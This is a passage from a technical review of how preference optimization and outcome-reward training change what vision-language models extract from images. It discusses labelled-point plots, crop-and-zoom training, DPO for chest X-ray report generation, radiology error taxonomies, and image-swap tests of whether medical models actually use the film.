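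Such losses can occur even when the encoder is frozen. In three 100-step runs with grey canvases and a frozen encoder, the model lost 45 to 51 of the named-point pairs it had solved before training, about one in six. The three runs lost many of the same pairs. The model newly failed 40 questions in all three runs, and on 39 of them it gave the same wrong answer each time. The errors therefore seem to come from systematic changes in the language model, since the encoder's vectors had not changed.

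### Rewards that depend on finding the target

If a model can earn its reward without using the image, training won't necessarily teach it to use the image. Ye and colleagues designed questions to prevent this. In one pair of plots, the question asks for the $x$-coordinate of the lowest of eight labelled points. The lowest point is K8 in both plots, but it moves from $(-1, -1)$ to $(6, -1)$, so the answer changes from −1 to 6. In other pairs, the edit makes a different point the lowest, or changes the picture without affecting the answer. The training set also includes questions about which point is lowest.

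The questions also had to be ones the model got right only some of the time, as GRPO requires. Before training, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each question with its picture and 16 without it. Without pictures, 0.3% of the answers were correct. For 92.9% of the questions, the picture made a correct answer more likely and the samples included both correct and incorrect answers.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with its encoder frozen, on plots with 20 points.

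| How the question identifies the point | Before training | Grey canvases, 30 steps | Real images, 30 steps | Real images, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By name, with an arrow | 61.0% | 64.0% | 82.0% | 89.0% |
| By name | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| By relation, such as "lowest" | 42.5% | almost no gain | 74.0% | 87.5% |
| By relation, where an edit changes which point is right | 43% | 44% | 78% | 88% |

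The grey-canvas comparison is less informative here than it was for geometry. Without pictures, the model almost never found a correct answer, so it received little reward except for format and could hardly have learned much. The comparison shows that the questions require pictures, but not what a model would learn if it could earn the same reward without relying on them.

Ye and colleagues addressed this with a second comparison, in which they kept the real images and added a caption to each training prompt. The model could often work out the answer from the caption. By step 30, its answers were correct 97% to 99% of the time, about as often as those of the model trained without captions. But when both models were tested with only pictures, the score for finding unnamed points had risen by 12.0 points for the model trained with captions and 32.3 for the other. Both models saw the same images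 and earned similar rewards, so the difference must come from what each had to do to earn them.

### Why this counts as learned search

Only one of the 20 points in the image is relevant here, and the question does not identify it. Because the encoder was frozen, the language model must have become better at selecting the right vectors or at using the ones it selects.

The results on individual questions show that it did both. After 30 steps, the model answered 148 of the 200 questions in the main set correctly, up from 85. The published percentages imply that the starting model could not identify the target in about 35 of those 200. On those 35, correct answers rose from 5 to 22. The model could hardly have got so many more coordinates right without finding more of the points, so this part of the gain is learned search.

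The other 165 questions account for more of the improvement, with correct answers rising from 80 to 126. On these, the starting model could already identify the lowest point when asked directly, but it often gave the wrong coordinate. Some of these mistakes may also be search errors, if the model can find a point when that is the whole task but not when it also has to report a value. Others are errors in reading the value. Accuracy rose by 21 points even when an arrow marked the target, which left little to search for.

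In pairs where an edit changes which point is lowest, the model chose the new lowest point far more often after training. This is further evidence that training improved search, because a model that had only learned to read coordinates more accurately could still read them from the wrong point.

These improvements are plausible because encoders often provide more information than later stages use. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* found that vision-language models do much better than CLIP on many visual tasks while using CLIP's encoder with the same weights. It attributes this partly to the models having access to a separate vector for each image patch and to the prompt influencing which patches count, a process close to search.

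It is less clear how far the learned skill extends. On separately designed plots where the question names a point, the share of pairs with both answers right rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. But scores changed by at most 5.3 points on two tests in other visual formats, which required reading marked values and tables. Ye and colleagues did not train or test this kind of search on natural photographs.

Training only on the plots also lowered accuracy on ordinary visual questions from 50.9% to 41.9%, mostly because of multiple-choice questions. Training on a mixture of one third plots and two thirds ordinary questions raised it to 51.9% and still produced more than 80% of the gain in finding unnamed points, while training on ordinary questions alone produced none of that gain.

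DPO could use the same plots by preferring the answer 6 to −1 for one picture and −1 to 6 for the other, much as SymMPO uses paired pictures. Ye and colleagues tested only outcome rewards, so their result shows that training on answers can teach search, but it doesn't show that DPO does.

### Training models to crop and zoom

Outcome rewards can also train search more explicitly when a model can choose which parts of an image to inspect. Rewarding the final answer then also makes the model more likely to request the crops that led to it. Ye and colleagues cite DeepEyes, which uses reinforcement learning to encourage models to "think with images", as an example of changing the evidence available to a model.

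The difficulty that Xiao and colleagues describe for written solutions applies here too. A model may crop an irrelevant corner and still answer correctly from the full picture, and the reward then reinforces a useless crop. Teaching the model to search requires questions that it can answer only after inspecting the right region.

A higher score after such training is also ambiguous, because a crop both selects a region and adds detail. For the two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that Chen and colleagues trained, however, the choice of region seems to have mattered more than the added detail.

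Researchers can measure this more directly by counting how often the crops contain the relevant object before and after training, then comparing accuracy on the questions where they do. A larger share of crops containing the object would mean better search, while higher accuracy once the object is in the crop would point to better recognition or decisions.

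## Preference optimization in models that read medical images

A radiology report can be wrong by omitting a finding or describing one that is not there. Preference-trained captioning models often hallucinate less partly because they mention less, and a report that omits a tumour is worse than one that mentions a doubtful shadow. Two studies from 2024 applied preference optimization to models that write chest X-ray reports. Both used MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports, and measured accuracy with scores that combine missed and invented findings.

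### Removing references to earlier scans

Report-writing models often compare a film with an earlier one that they never received, for example by stating that the heart is unchanged. They learn this from the reports of radiologists, who usually have the earlier film. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, tried to remove these comparisons with DPO. They chose 19,806 studies whose reports probably contained them and had GPT-4 edit the reports line by line. It changed "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present", and deleted lines that gave no information about the current film. They then used the edited report as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one.

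Words such as "worsened" identify the rejected report, so a model can learn this preference without using the film. This is harmless here because a single film can never support a comparison with another.

The researchers also tried giving less weight to the lines that GPT-4 had left alone. In their version of the loss, the log probability of a report is

$$\sum_i w_i \log \pi(y_i \mid m, q, y_{<i})$$

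where $w_i$ is 1 for a line that GPT-4 changed or deleted and $\gamma$ for any other line. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the unedited lines. In the table, RadGraph-F1 measures how well the findings in a model's reports match those in the radiologists' reports. The last column comes from experts who read the reports for 33 studies.

| Further training | Lines per report that cite an earlier scan | RadGraph-F1 | Reports with a major error |
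|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 0.201 | 64% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on edited reports | 1.28 | 0.260 | 61% |
| DPO, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.42 | 0.194 | 64% |
| DPO, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.28 | 0.175 | 85% |
| DPO, $\gamma = 0$ | 0.39 | 0.197 | 70% |

DPO removed most of the comparisons but did not improve the match with the radiologists' findings. Supervised fine-tuning improved that match but did not remove most of the comparisons. The cancellation argument predicts this for such pairs. The edited and original reports describe nearly the same findings, so DPO subtracts most of the training signal about the film, while fine-tuning trains on every line. In Song and colleagues' experiments, DPO did better than fine-tuning on visual tests, so the ranking of the two methods depends on what the pairs contain.

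The experts counted a difference from the radiologist's report as a major error if it would probably change the patient's care, whether the model had missed something or invented it. The rise to 85% is a difference of seven reports out of 33. It is probably not all due to chance, because the same model's RadGraph-F1 also fell significantly. Banerjee and colleagues trained with LoRA and do not specify whether DPO changed the vision encoder.

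### Rewarding reports that match the radiologist's

In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) made preference pairs of reports that differ in their findings. They had a model write four reports for each film and scored each one against the radiologist's report. The highest-scoring report became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. They built one set of pairs with scores from GREEN, a language model that grades radiology reports, and another with scores from BERTScore, a general measure of text similarity. They trained two models, CheXagent on 80,000 films and CheXagent-2 on about 148,000, with the vision encoder frozen in both.

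The models were tested with CheXbert, software that extracts 14 labels, such as "fracture" and "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung), from a report. CheXagent's average F1 score rose from 47.9 to 53.7 with DPO on the BERTScore pairs, and to 54.6 with a related method, KTO. CheXagent-2's score rose from 55.1 to 56.4 with the GREEN pairs, but was 55.0 with the BERTScore pairs.

F1 treats a missed finding and an invented one alike:

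$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{found}}{2 \times \text{found} + \text{missed} + \text{invented}}$$

With the GREEN pairs, CheXagent-2's score for pleural effusion rose from 0.720 to 0.738. Suppose 100 films show an effusion, and before training the model found 72 of them and wrongly reported an effusion on 28 other films. It could reach the new score by finding three more effusions, by making five fewer false reports, or by missing four more effusions while making twelve fewer false reports. The published scores fit all three cases, so they cannot show whether the trained model misses fewer effusions.

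Hein and colleagues also report scores for individual findings, which are more informative, for twelve trained versions that differ in starting model, method and preference pairs. In all twelve, the scores for effusion and an enlarged heart rose and the score for fractures fell. CheXagent-2's fracture score fell from 0.330 to 0.255 or 0.271, depending on the pairs. A report usually describes a fracture in one short sentence, so leaving it out may hardly change how similar the report is to the radiologist's. But the twelve versions come from only two starting models and share a test set, so they are much weaker evidence than twelve separate experiments.

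The improvement in reports did not carry over to direct questions about X-rays. On six other tasks, including naming diseases and answering questions, CheXagent averaged 76.0% before training and between 75.4% and 76.2% afterwards. CheXagent-2 stayed at 82.2%. If training had taught the models to recognize more, some of these scores should have risen. The models may have become better at reporting what they could already recognize, which would correct decision errors. Or they may have learned to recognize more but use this only when writing reports.

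Part of CheXagent's gain probably comes from the way the researchers generated its test reports. They sampled each word from the model's probabilities, so training that made its better reports more probable would raise the average score even if the model got no better at interpreting the films. CheXagent had generated all the preferred reports itself, and on the training films those selected using GREEN averaged 64.8 on the CheXbert measure, against 46.3 for the rejected ones. CheXagent-2, which always output its most probable word in the test, gained much less, though it also had less room to improve.

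Preference optimization made these models' outputs longer, the opposite of its effect on the captioning models. The preferred reports were slightly longer than the rejected ones, and when Hein and colleagues chose the DPO settings with the best GREEN score, CheXagent's reports grew from 56 words to 140, mostly through repetition. When they instead divided the GREEN score of any report longer than the radiologist's by the ratio of the two lengths, the settings they chose produced reports of 69 words.

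A radiologist also examined three cases. In one, the original CheXagent-2 missed small effusions on both sides, and the version trained with DPO on GREEN pairs reported them. In another, the original described a shadow in the right lower lung, although the patient's radiologist had found nothing acute, and the trained version left it out. Training can evidently correct both kinds of error, but three hand-picked cases are not enough to estimate how often it does.

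### Sorting errors by the model's written reasoning

Other researchers have tried to find out where medical models fail by reading the reasoning the models write before answering. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* uses 50 difficult cases, each with one image. In August 2025, radiologists correctly diagnosed 83% of them, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best of five models, 30%. Newer models have since replaced all five, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

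The taxonomy is likely to last longer. Its perceptual errors are failing to mention a visible finding, describing one that is absent, and putting a real one in the wrong place. Its interpretive errors are linking a finding to the wrong disease and settling on a diagnosis too soon. A communication error occurs when the conclusion contradicts the findings listed before it. GPT-5 described the flattened diaphragms of overinflated lungs and then called the film normal, which, judging from its written reasoning, is a clear candidate for a decision error. In another image, it failed to mention a swelling at the end of a ureter and described cysts in two normal kidneys.

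*RadLE* describes perceptual errors as prevalent but gives no counts. *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (Jing, Jia and colleagues, 2025) found more reasoning failures than perceptual ones when neurologists sorted 100 wrong answers to Neural-MedBench, a set of 200 tasks about brain scans and patient histories. The neurologists classed 51% as reasoning failures, where the model had identified the key findings but drawn the wrong conclusion, and 27% as perceptual failures. The rest were gaps in knowledge, visual hallucinations and statements poorly grounded in the evidence.

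Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. RadLE gives a model only an image, but Neural-MedBench also gives it the patient's history. A history of sudden weakness on one side suggests a stroke even without the scan, so a model can name the right finding without detecting it in the image. A neurologist reading the answer would then record any error as a reasoning failure, although the model may have extracted nothing from the image.

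When a model's written reasoning omits a finding, the model may never have used it, may have failed to recognize it, or may have recognized it and left it out, as Gemini did with the hospital ward in the study by Murlidaran and Eckstein. A correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning either. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which more than a third of GPT-4V's correct answers to clinical image questions came with flawed reasoning, most often about the image.

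Experts also disagree about what causes a model's errors. Lotfinia and colleagues asked two radiologists to sort 22 answers, nearly all of them wrong, by likely cause. The radiologists chose the same category for seven, hardly more than expected by chance (κ = 0.078). Percentages such as 51% and 27% could therefore change a lot with different annotators.

In *RadLE*, GPT-5's accuracy was 25% at the lowest reasoning effort and 26% at the highest, which took six times as long. This is weak evidence against poor reasoning as the main problem. More reasoning cannot recover a finding that the model did not extract from the image, though it may also fail to help for other reasons.

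### Changing the film and keeping the question

Lotfinia and colleagues changed the film and checked whether the answer changed, so they did not have to interpret what the models wrote. They gave eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of them about whether a film showed a particular finding. Two of the systems were language models that received only the question. One of them, MedGemma-27B-text, answered 55.3% correctly, a higher score than two of the five multimodal models achieved. It answered 91.8% correctly on the 452 questions where the finding was present, because it nearly always answered "yes".

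The main test replaced the film with another patient's. A model that uses the film should change its answer if the new film differs on the finding in question, and keep it otherwise. The table shows how often each system changed an answer it had originally got right.

| System | New film differs on the finding | New film agrees on the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% |
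| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Classifiers on a separate vision encoder | 59.5% | 17.7% |

The gap between the two columns roughly equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate on the new films. By this measure, three multimodal models used the film, though they left about half of their originally correct answers unchanged when the finding had changed. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it changed. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" whatever the film showed, so its answers gave no information about the film.

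The last row gives results for simple classifiers, one for each finding, trained on the output of a frozen encoder called RAD-DINO. They did better than every multimodal model. The comparison resembles the one by Fu and colleagues, except that none of the multimodal models uses RAD-DINO as its encoder. The result shows that the films contain information the models do not use, but does not establish whether their own encoders capture it.

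The researchers also blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed only 17.5% to 33.5% of the correct answers from the three models that used the film. When radiologists answered the same kind of question with the area hidden, one changed 38.4% of their correct answers and another only 13.3%, so the models' low rates don't establish that they rarely looked at the right place. Much of the evidence may lie outside the marked area. In a sample of 120 marked areas, one radiologist judged 58 accurate and another 47. Hiding a region is therefore a poor test for search errors unless people have checked what remains visible.

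### Why more caution would not match the radiologists

Two radiologists read 200 films, half of which showed the finding in question. They answered 86.0% and 82.0% correctly, while the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. Inventing findings was a larger problem on this test than missing them. The systems that used the film found about as many of the abnormalities as the radiologists did, but answered "yes" for 40% to 49% of the films without the finding.

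Preference optimization seems able to correct that fault by making the models more cautious, and signal detection theory gives an estimate of how much that would help. The radiologists' results imply $d'$ values of about 2.2 and 1.9. For the best system, an accuracy of 73% with a false-alarm rate in that range implies a $d'$ between 1.3 and 1.7. If training moved its criterion to the neutral point without changing $d'$, its accuracy would reach 75% to 80%. Each $d'$ has a sampling error of about 0.2, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Still, more caution would probably close only part of it, and closing the rest would require the model to tell films apart better.

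On 80 films that all showed abnormalities, three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%, while LLaVA-Med scored 100% by answering "yes" every time. A test made up only of such films counts missed findings but not invented ones, so it rewards a model that reports abnormalities whether or not they are present.

### Preference pairs drawn from reports

Lotfinia and colleagues' results suggest what a model could learn from preference training on radiology reports, although they did not study such training. In 696 of their questions, the model had to judge whether a sentence from a report described the film. Most of the sentences contained an inserted error. Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B, which had the films, were no better than the text-only model at telling true sentences from false ones when both kinds were weighted equally. Developers often make rejected answers with similar edits. A model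 that can barely use the film to detect an edit will probably more easily learn any clue the edit leaves in the text.

Such clues are common. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026) first tested their error detector on reports with inserted errors and found that a model given only the report also scored well. Hein and colleagues avoided edits by comparing whole reports from the same model, but differences in length or phrasing could still reveal which one was preferred. Training on their pairs without the images, as Wang and colleagues did with Bunny, would show how much of the gain depends on the images.

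Reports also contain information that the film doesn't show, because radiologists know the patient's history and have seen earlier scans. A scorer that rewards similarity to such a report can reward a model for guessing that information. In one case the radiologist examined for Hein and colleagues, the version of CheXagent-2 trained with GREEN called the heart and the centre of the chest "stable", though it had no earlier film. Banerjee and colleagues had trained their model to stop making this kind of statement.

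Cheng and colleagues avoided text clues by leaving the reports unedited and changing the evidence. They took one report that mentions a finding and one that does not, and combined each with two sets of image-classifier scores, one high for that finding and one low. Each report is correct with one set of scores and wrong with the other, so a detector that reads only the text judges exactly half of the combinations correctly. The same design would work for DPO, with two films and their reports paired as in SymMPO.

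Balancing the combinations does not remove every shortcut. A simple classifier given only broad facts, such as whether the report mentioned any abnormality and whether any score was high, judged 94.0% of the combinations correctly when one of the reports described no abnormality. When both reports described some abnormality, its accuracy fell to 56.3%, while the trained detector's was still 98.3%. A model trained on a normal film and an abnormal one could likewise learn only to recognize that something is wrong. For it to learn a particular finding, both films should be abnormal and differ only in that finding.
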